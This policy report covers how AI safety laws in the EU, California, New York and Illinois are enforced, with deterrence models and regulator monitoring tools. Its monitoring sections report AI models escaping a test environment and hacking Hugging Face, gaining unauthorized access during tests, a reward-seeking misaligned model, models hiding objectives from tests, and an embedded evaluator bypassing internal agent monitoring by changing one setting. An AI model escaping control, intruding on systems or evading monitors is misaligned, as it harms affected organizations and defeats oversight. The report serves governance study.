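# Enforcing Binding Safety Rules on Commercial AI Developers and Their Contractors

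## Binding safety rules for AI developers and who enforces them

Binding safety rules for AI developers are legal duties on frontier developers, the usual term for companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Each law uses computing power or revenue to define which companies it covers. Lawmakers' main concerns are AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over a model, all of which are listed in the opening findings of California's statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). For years these companies decided for themselves how to test a model for dangerous abilities and what to do about the results. Since 2025 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have turned part of that practice into law.

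A binding mandate is a legal safety duty whose breach a public authority or court can sanction. Enforcement means detecting a breach, proving it, and then imposing a sanction or ordering a correction. A company's published promise, however detailed, is not a binding mandate, because no public authority or court can sanction the company for breaking it.

### The White House Accord as a contrast

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The one-page document has no legal force, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*; Trump called it "morally binding". Each signatory is to set up four layers of control: internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, an internal team that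 checks that those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them again, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

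None of these measures is weak in itself, and Illinois law also requires one of them, the outside audit. But if a signatory never hires the auditor, no authority can fine it under the accord. From 2028, the Illinois Attorney General will be able to sue a large developer for up to $1 million for the same omission. The accord also does not cover Microsoft, whose chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign. A statute covers every company that meets its definition, whether or not the company agrees to it.

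Federal policy earlier in 2026 also relied on voluntary participation. An executive order set up government vetting of the most advanced systems for national security risks, for up to a month before public release, but Newsday (2026) reported that developers could choose whether to take part.

The accord may still matter because it applies across the whole country and its signatories undertook to adopt the controls whether or not they become mandatory, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The document also leaves room for the measures to enter laws or regulations later. California already forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A large developer that falsely announced, in bad faith, that it had the accord's controls in place could therefore face a penalty for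 the announcement, though not for the missing controls.

### The links of enforcement

A mandate works only if it imposes a duty on the company and someone can find out what the company does, determine whether it broke the duty, sanction it if it did, and make it correct the fault. The state laws show how each of these elements can be weak.

A regulator may see a danger clearly but have no ground to act on it if no duty covers the conduct that causes it. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts, in effect the model itself) counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft of weights that hurts nobody does not by itself have to be reported. A California Legislature analysis of the bill shows that this limit was deliberate, because amendments narrowed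 certain categories of incident to those that result in harm.

Enforcement also depends on reliable information, because a company that conceals problems can avoid duties that honest companies bear. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, SB 53 has companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. But the statute provides few means of verification. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews developers' incident reports and receives summaries of their risk assessments. The statute does not authorize the Office to search a developer's files or test a model, although the Attorney General may have investigative powers under other laws.

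Someone must also decide whether the facts amount to a breach. In California, a court decides this after the Attorney General sues. The company has some room to argue, because the statute's ban on misleading statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Without a body that can make such a finding, a safety dispute remains a disagreement between the company and its critics. The accord provides no such body, since the outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

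The three state laws have a less obvious gap in their penalties. A company that has trained a model above the computing threshold but earns $500 million a year or less must publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause covers only "large" frontier developers, which earn more than $500 million. Unless another statute provides a penalty, the Attorney General cannot fine the smaller company for breaching these duties, so they are hardly binding mandates by the definition above.

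A company can pay a fine and still keep a faulty model on sale. The civil-penalty clauses in California, New York and Illinois provide only for fines, not for orders to repair a safeguard or withdraw a model. European law does provide for such orders.

### What the four laws require

California was the first state to adopt such rules. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act in December 2025. Governor Hochul objected in a signing memorandum that the act's obligations lacked specificity, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements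 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats it as the third state law to use the same template, with a large addition, an annual independent audit. Neither earlier state requires one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The details below follow the engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same penalties and audit date for the signed act.

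The EU AI Act is older and broader. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. The EU gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
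|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market; further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Frontier developers (a model above 10^26 training operations); further duties for large ones (over $500 million annual revenue, with affiliates) | Same thresholds as California, for models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California |
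| Main duties | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content; for systemic risk also model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers also a safety framework that they publish and follow, and summaries of risk from internal use | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement every two years | As New York, with yearly disclosure statements and a yearly independent audit for large developers |
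| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and makes rules | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency also receives reports |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Same amounts as New York |
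| Start | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement powers 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Source | The Act; Stan | AGORA; Goodwin | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly; Latham & Watkins |

The three state laws all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A loss in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

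Each state law centres on a safety framework, a document in which the developer sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. California lists ten topics the framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer writes the framework, but the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer fails to follow it, which makes a voluntary practice binding. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

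Small differences in wording affect how much the authorities learn, and when. A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. In New York, it has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever is earlier. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California lets a large developer choose its own schedule for the summaries of internal risk, as long as the schedule is reasonable and the developer communicates it in writing, while in New York the new office has to agree to the schedule. That office can also consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could require more information without another act of the legislature.

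The Illinois audit covers compliance with the framework and transparency duties. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted information and must describe any material departures from the law in its report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

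California and New York both lowered their maximum penalties during the legislative process. California's legislature cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its two maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The European maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it starts to rise once turnover passes €500 million and reaches €300 million at a turnover of €10 billion. Whether penalties of either size deter a company also depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught.

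Federal law may also override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California can designate a federal reporting standard at least equivalent to its own. A developer may then choose to follow that standard, and failing to meet it counts as a breach of the state law.

### The European enforcer's powers

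The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, has had full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The EU AI Act lists these powers roughly in order of severity.

The mildest measure is the information request, a formal demand that the company hand over documents or answer questions. The Commission must state its purpose and legal basis, specify what it wants and set a deadline. Stan stresses that a refusal can be fined as an offence in itself, and the Act treats incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers the same way. The Commission can therefore punish a company for withholding information without first proving the breach that the information might reveal.

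The Commission can evaluate a model itself if it cannot tell from the documents whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts. It may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can also fine providers that refuse access.

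The Commission can also require changes. It can ask a provider to comply with its duties or, where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The states' penalty clauses do not provide for such corrections. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties intentionally or negligently, or for defying the Commission's demands, and the provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. On paper, then, the European system covers every step of enforcement, while the states rely far more on what developers, their employees and, in Illinois, their auditors choose or are obliged to disclose.

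### Developer, contractor, regulator

Whether any of these rules works depends on three parties with different things to gain: the developer, its contractors and the regulator.

A developer may release a model too early because it bears only part of the harm an accident would cause. Suppose a company gains G by releasing a model a month early, and doing so adds a probability p of an accident that does total harm H. The company bears only a share s of that harm, through damages, lost customers and the like. If it counts only its own money, it releases early whenever G is greater than p × s × H. If it counted the harm to everyone, it would release early only when G is greater than p × H.

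In a hypothetical example, an early release earns a company $20 million but adds a 1% risk of an accident causing $5 billion in harm, of which the company would bear 10%. The company's expected loss from an accident is $5 million, so it still expects to gain $15 million, while outsiders have an expected loss of $45 million. The company therefore has a reason to go ahead even though the release has an expected net loss of $30 million overall. This incentive exists even when everyone acts in good faith and judges the risk correctly. Developers have a similar incentive to conceal faults, because a developer that discloses one bears the lost sales while much of the benefit goes to people who can now protect themselves.

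The same calculation shows how strict rules can go wrong. Customers also gain from an earlier release, and if their gain in the example exceeded $30 million, delay would be the more expensive choice. A regulator that counts only accidents will hold back models it should let through.

A contractor is a separate firm that a developer pays to do part of its work, such as testing, handling data or hosting. It has a financial incentive to keep the developer satisfied, and it may be the first to notice a fault. The state laws nevertheless place their duties on the developer. California's legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, which cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's act preserves a large developer's right to argue that some other person or firm was responsible for a harm.

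The regulator doesn't profit from an early release, but its budget, political superiors and officials' career concerns can influence its decisions. It also depends on the developers it supervises for much of what it knows. In New York and Illinois it will depend on them for money too, since both states charge large frontier developers proportionate shares of the cost of administering the law. This arrangement spares taxpayers and gives the office a source of funds.

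## When a penalty changes what a company does

A fine deters a company only if breaking the rule looks like a worse bet than keeping it. Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, worked this out for offences of every kind, from robbery to tax evasion. People offend, in his account, when they expect more benefit from the offence than from spending the same time and resources on something else. For a company facing a safety rule, the condition for deterrence is:

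q × F > G

G is the extra profit the company makes by breaking the rule, including the compliance costs it saves. F is everything the sanction costs the company, in money and lost business. The probability q covers detecting the breach, proving it and imposing a sanction. If an authority notices half of all breaches, can prove half of those and imposes a sanction in 80% of the proven cases, q is 20%.

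In the earlier example, releasing a model a month early brought a company $20 million, a net gain of $15 million after its own expected accident losses. If the early release also breaks the law and q is 20%, the sanction has to cost more than $75 million to change the decision. California's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, ties the amount to the severity of the breach, up to $1 million per violation. Even if the company were certain to lose in court, the Attorney General would have to prove at least 16 violations at the maximum rate to outweigh that gain, and the clause gives no rule for counting violations.

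A $75 million sanction would stop this release, but it would not make the company take account of everyone else's losses. The expected loss to outsiders was $45 million, so at the same q the sanction would have to be $225 million to make the company bear that loss. The company would then still go ahead with any early release worth more than $50 million to it. Becker thought some offences should go unpunished, because catching offenders costs money and the offence may bring real gains. A safety regulator could more easily accept that reasoning for a late report than for a risk of mass death.

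Becker also compared a higher chance of conviction with a heavier punishment. If offenders care only about the average outcome, a 10% rise in either has the same effect. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to the heavier punishment, and those who like risk respond more to the higher chance. Raising fines costs little because the money only changes hands, while detection requires paying for investigators and courts. A government that only wanted to save money could therefore catch few offenders and impose enormous fines on them. The state AI laws rule this out by capping the fine. With a cap of $1 million, the expected fine per violation is at most $1 million, and it is lower if some violations go undetected.

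### Three premises

The condition assumes that a company calculates whether breaking a rule is worthwhile. Companies also break rules because nobody read them, or because the manager who decides on a launch has different interests from the owners. Becker said his approach did not require perfect knowledge or instant calculation, and it allows for people who are less willing to break the law. A fine can still reduce careless breaches, but only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to pay for compliance staff in advance.

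It also assumes that the company knows q. In practice, the company has to rely on its own estimate, and AI developers have little to base one on, since SB 53 and the European Commission's power to fine both took effect only in 2026. Developers also can't easily predict what a court will call a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that what counts as violating one's own framework under SB 53 "remains legally unclear". Depending on how confident it is, a company may respond to this uncertainty by doing more than the law requires or by assuming it would win in court.

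The last premise is that the company can pay. Once a fine exceeds the company's assets, making it larger adds no deterrence. The biggest developers can pay the maximum fine very easily, which is the opposite problem.

### The ceilings against one company's revenue

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The reported run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion. The table below is calculated from these unaudited figures.

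| Sanction | Cost to the company | Equivalent in total revenue at the July 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| EU maximum, based on 2025 turnover | under $270 million | about a day and a half |
| EU maximum if the previous year's turnover had been $65 billion | $1.95 billion | 11 days |
| 30-day exclusion from a market assumed to bring 20% of revenue | $1.07 billion | 6 days |

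The large gap between the two EU figures comes from growth. The European Commission's *Article 101* page ties the 3% ceiling to turnover "in the preceding financial year". If Anthropic's revenue grew during 2025, its turnover that year must have been below its year-end run rate, so the ceiling is less than $270 million. A company whose revenue is seven times last year's faces a maximum of about 0.4% of its current revenue. That share gets closer to 3% as growth slows, and exceeds 3% if revenue shrinks. If the reference year is the one before the decision, a slow investigation would raise a growing company's ceiling, but the company would have kept its gain in the meantime.

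Whether a fine deters a breach depends on how it compares with the company's gain from that breach, not with minutes of revenue. Revenue also isn't profit, so a company that spends most of its income on computing will feel a $270 million fine more than the table suggests. At a q of 20%, that fine deters any breach worth less than $54 million, including the early release in the example. But a month's head start may be worth far more to a company of this size. If releasing its main model a month early raised that month's revenue by 5%, the company would take in about $270 million more, before costs. Even certain detection would then barely deter it.

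Actual fines may also be well below the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The provider can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, but the Court can increase it as well as reduce or cancel it.

### Sanctions other than a fine

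Excluding a model from a market for 30 days would cost the company in the table about four times the EU's maximum fine. This cost depends on current revenue, so it keeps pace with the company's growth. The exclusion also stops people in that market from using a dangerous model. Before the Commission requests such a restriction, its AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The fine for refusing the request has the same 3% ceiling, so a provider willing to pay it could in principle keep refusing for some time.

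Regulators will also hesitate to use such a sanction, because hospitals, banks and software firms that had built on the model would lose it too and would complain to the same government. If the company faced a 20% chance of a $270 million fine and only a 5% chance of exclusion, the expected cost of each would be about $54 million.

Daily penalties discourage companies from delaying compliance. Once an authority has found the breach, the company is unlikely to escape the penalty, so the daily amount only has to exceed what the company gains from another day of delay. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement adds up to $365,000 a year, which may be enough to make a company file the statement but would not make it withdraw a profitable model. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but doesn't set an amount.

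Courts can also order a company to stop doing something or to repair a fault. Such an order makes the next case simpler, because the authority only has to show that the company disobeyed it, and courts have their own penalties for disobedience. The state AI penalty clauses provide only for fines, so an Attorney General who wanted such an order would need a basis for it in other law.

### Starting gently, with something in reserve

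A regulator with several sanctions has to decide which to use first. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended starting with persuasion and, only if the company fails to cooperate, moving up through warnings and fines to the loss of a licence. They drew the sanctions as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. The mild steps work because the company knows the regulator can impose severe ones. Many companies also want to comply, and a regulator that punishes them at once may lose their goodwill and the information they would have volunteered.

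The EU's powers, which range from requesting information to withdrawing a model from the market, fit this pattern fairly well. A state Attorney General can send a stern letter but can follow it only with a lawsuit for a limited fine. Escalation also requires time and breaches that can be fixed. If a company's first breach lets someone steal a model's weights, a warning is a poor response because nobody can take the copies back.

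Winston Harrington's 1988 article on enforcement with limited penalties tried to explain why companies in the United States seemed to comply with pollution rules much of the time, even though regulators inspected rarely and seldom fined the violators they found. Harrington showed that complying could be rational if the regulator treats companies according to their record. In his model, the regulator divides companies into a lenient group and a strict group. A company caught breaking the rules in the lenient group moves to the strict one, where it faces closer inspection and higher fines, and it can return by complying.

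Suppose compliance costs a company $10 million a year, while breaking the rules in the strict group costs it an average of $6 million a year in fines. If the company considered only one year at a time, it would break the rules and pay the fines. But suppose complying gets it back to the lenient group after an average of two years, and it can then break the rules for an average of five years before an inspector returns it to the strict group without fining it. This seven-year cycle costs $20 million, or just under $3 million a year, compared with $6 million a year if it keeps breaking the rules in the strict group. The company therefore complies while it is in the strict group.

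The company also breaks the rules for five years out of seven. Harrington's mechanism gets some compliance from fines that would otherwise produce none, which is useful for frequent, modest harms such as excess emissions. It offers less protection when a single breach could be catastrophic. It relies on repeated inspections, but the state AI laws do not provide for routine inspections by the authorities.

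### Approval as leverage

A regulator has much more leverage when a company needs permission for its next product. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some versions even develop it, until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. American authorities approve new aircraft types and medicines this way. None of the four AI laws requires a developer to wait for approval, and the federal vetting scheme of 2026 was voluntary.

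*Certified Safe* (2024) describes how approval could work for AI, modeled mainly on aircraft certification. A developer planning to train a model above a computing threshold would first need authorization. During training, the regulator would draw up the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The regulator would issue a permit, with conditions for use and continued monitoring, only after the experiments' results had satisfied the requirements.

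This changes both sides of the deterrence condition. The regulator can stop a release without first discovering and proving a fault, because a developer without sufficient evidence has no right to release. It can also penalize past concealment by demanding more proof the next time. In the running example, each month of delay costs the company $20 million, so if the regulator responded to concealment by taking six months longer over the next model, the company would lose $120 million without any fine. If q is 20%, the expected cost would be $24 million, which exceeds the $15 million temptation.

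Approval also brings problems that fines do not. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned use among the main ones, such as a developer using a model internally before the regulator has cleared it. Regulators would also need requirements that establish safety, and reliable experiments to test them. Both are far better developed for aircraft than for AI. Review delays good models as well as bad ones, and deadlines limit the delay but weaken the check. When Congress first required safety evidence for new drugs in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, it gave the regulator only 60 days to refuse one. Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962, after another drug disaster.

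### Two tests from workplace safety

Workplace safety offers better evidence on whether enforcement changes behaviour, because injuries are common enough to count. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that California had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces it had not chosen. The sample came from high-injury industries and covered 1996 to 2006. According to the Department of Labor's review of the study, which has the same title, injuries fell by an average of 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no change in sales, employment, credit ratings or the companies' survival.

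The Department rated the causal evidence as moderate rather than high. The researchers did not have the list from which California drew the names, so they built the comparison group by matching companies on industry, region and other features. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. Still, the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to selection.

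The result is evidence against the claim that enforcement must damage business, at least for inspections of this kind. It is weaker evidence about fines, because factory inspectors point out hazards as well as threatening penalties, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

The effect of publicity is easier to isolate. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties reached a cutoff of $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared what happened around workplaces just above the cutoff and just below it. The violations on either side were much alike, but only those above it led to a press release. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers had no obvious reason to fight for a penalty just under it.

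Johnson (2017), an earlier draft also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, reports that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, a fall of 73%. Serious accidents also fell. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduced later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. Reading about a neighbour's penalty therefore seems to have changed employers' behaviour more than being inspected did.

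The best-known figure from this research is less certain. The published article equates one press release with 210 inspections, while the 2017 draft gave "at least 40". Johnson told Safety+Health magazine (*‘Regulation by Shaming’*, 2020) that the calculation involved assumptions, including one about how many similar workplaces OSHA inspects within 31 miles after a press release. The large local effect does not depend on this calculation.

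*Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's article, notes that workplaces improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak. Bad publicity apparently put pressure on employers only when workers could use it to demand changes. AI developers have few unions, but they compete for researchers and for business customers who can go elsewhere. A published finding of a safety breach might drive away people in either group. It might also have little effect, since these companies are constantly in the news and many customers care more about what a model can do than about its safety record.

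### When a weak rule lowers safety

A weak rule can be worse than useless if it leads one company to leave safety work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety, then the specialist adds to it, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

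In one numerical example, the developer and the specialist reach a safety level of 0.50 without regulation. If a regulator requires only the specialist to reach at least 0.49, safety falls to 0.49.

The reason is clearest when each company's share of revenue is fixed at half. Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25 and earns a profit of 0.1875. With the rule, the developer can contribute nothing, because the specialist must reach the minimum of 0.49 on its own. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's drops to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business. The formulas also imply larger falls in safety. With the same split, a minimum of 0.38 lowers safety to 0.38, but a minimum of 0.37 changes nothing, because the developer then earns more by investing as before.

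Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect in every version of the simple model where both companies share the revenue. They also find that rules for both companies can help everyone. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the specialist must bring the total to 1.00, safety doubles and both can earn more than without regulation. Each company wanted to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the rules provide that assurance.

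The model assumes that companies always meet the minimum, so it shows the effect of low standards rather than poor enforcement. Poor enforcement can reverse the result. If the developer expected the specialist to ignore the rule and add only its usual 0.25, the developer would earn 0.125 by contributing nothing and 0.1875 by investing, so it would keep investing. The model also treats safety as one quantity that either company can supply. A specialist that adapts an AI model for medical advice can add checks on its answers, but it probably can't remove a dangerous ability that the developer trained into it. If a real developer stopped investing in safety, the damage could therefore be greater than in these calculations.

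Safety rules could backfire if lawmakers relaxed developers' duties and relied on rules for the companies that build products on the models. The four AI laws avoid this by placing their main duties on the developer.

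## How a regulator finds out what happens inside a developer

A penalty deters only if an authority can discover the breach. Monitoring means continually collecting information about what a developer does. An audit, like the one Illinois will require, is narrower because the auditor reports only whether the company met a written standard. Monitoring may also reveal a danger that the standard doesn't mention.

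A regulator can learn much less about an AI developer from outside than an environmental inspector can learn about a factory by sampling the river beside it. The developer holds the model's weights, the training records and the logs of what its models did, and it employs most of the people who can interpret them. Some risks arise before any release, because developers use their newest models internally to write code, run experiments and test other models. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A regulator that examined only products on the market would have missed the danger.

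### Requests, reports and documents

The simplest way for a regulator to find out what happens inside a developer is to ask the developer. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, who has represented providers of general-purpose AI models, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties.

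Officials can send an information request to every provider at once, and the threat of a fine for false answers makes the replies more trustworthy. But they can only ask about problems they have reason to suspect. To widen its sources, the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models.

A regulator can learn from incident reports about problems it didn't know to ask about, but only if the developer notices them. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic did not detect these incidents at first. A 15-day or 72-hour reporting deadline would not have helped until someone noticed them.

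The developer must also decide that an event meets the legal definition. Most of California's categories require actual harm, so many near misses go unreported. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out one exception. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The California Legislature also exempted incident reports from public-records requests. This protects sensitive details and may make companies more candid, but outsiders can't check the reports against other sources.

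Internal documents can show how a company reached a decision. For example, they may reveal that it tested a safeguard only against weak attacks. Documents are less useful for practices that nobody wrote down, and staff may write more cautiously if they expect a regulator to read them. Companies also worry about having to disclose documents in lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

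An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish more about the risks of internal use. Amendments replaced publication with the confidential summaries the state now receives, according to a California Assembly analysis.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained much more through voluntary cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered a detailed questionnaire about internal use and monitoring. A regulator could ask for similar material, but it would need staff who understood the answers.

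### What tests of a model can establish

Testing a model gives a regulator evidence that the developer did not produce. The European Commission can demand access to a model to test it, while Britain's AI Security Institute has relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Outside testers usually send the model tasks through an interface and examine what it does. They may discover that it can help with a cyberattack, but they won't learn which of the company's own systems it can reach or whether anyone reads the alerts when it misbehaves.

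A more fundamental objection is that no such test can prove that a model has no hidden objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that laws and policies increasingly rely on that claim, and on the claim that a model won't escape control. Tests record only what a model does while someone is testing it, so a model that hides its objective during tests would produce the same record as a model that never had one.

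Seth and Sankarapu compared the access each law's evidence seems to assume with the access independent verifiers can get. They gave California's SB 53 their worst grade. They gave the EU's systemic-risk duties a middle grade because better access arrangements could close the gap. They accept that tests are good enough to show that a model has a particular ability, or to measure bias.

To check for hidden objectives, Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In research they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But outside verifiers usually lack the access needed to run a probe. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that the science of interpreting models' internals isn't yet enough on its own.

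A regulator can use evidence that falls short of proof. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model with one would pass the tests 30% of the time, while a model without one would always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it has a hidden objective falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.90), or about 3%. If a model with a hidden objective would also pass every time, the chance stays at 10%.

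The value of a test therefore depends on how hard it is to fool. Inspectors can make concealment harder by testing versions of the model saved earlier in training, or by searching the logs of its ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. They can also assume that the model is hostile and check whether the company's safeguards would stop it. None of these methods requires inspectors to prove what the model's goals are.

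The choice of behavioural test also affects whether a problem is found. Charnock and colleagues describe "Hacker-Opus", a reward-seeking Anthropic model whose severe misalignment the company's automated evaluations missed. The problem showed up in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, which the model was very willing to join.

The state laws also don't require developers to prove that their models have no hidden objectives, and a regulator can largely tell from a company's records whether it followed its own framework. Seth and Sankarapu anticipate this reply by distinguishing what satisfies a statute from what an outsider can verify. Their objection remains strong for a model that can conceal its behaviour in every setting, because it would produce the same test results as a safe model.

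### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessments place outside evaluators in the developer's offices with access much like an employee's. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from one Anthropic program, Claude Code, so changing a single setting that altered the label let an agent's activity bypass monitoring. METR called this bypass "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

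In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organization GovAI, published a plan for making such work routine. They recommend starting with how the company monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use.

- **Access.** Evaluators would see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. They would use internal systems, interview staff and read documents. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing any further request.
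- **Duration.** Evaluators would stay continuously, because a company can change its models and safeguards soon after a visit. Periodic reviews would be a temporary substitute.
- **Reporting.** They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. A senior employee responsible for safety would answer for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. Charnock and colleagues want a route to government in exceptional cases, but doubt that companies will readily accept one while the scheme is voluntary.
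- **Safeguards.** Company-owned laptops, activity logs and limits on taking material away would protect trade secrets. Evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest and retain control of their reports, and the contract would protect them from lawsuits over good-faith work.

Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants are an older model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, stations at least two at each plant. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees and prohibit the operator from warning staff that an inspector has arrived.

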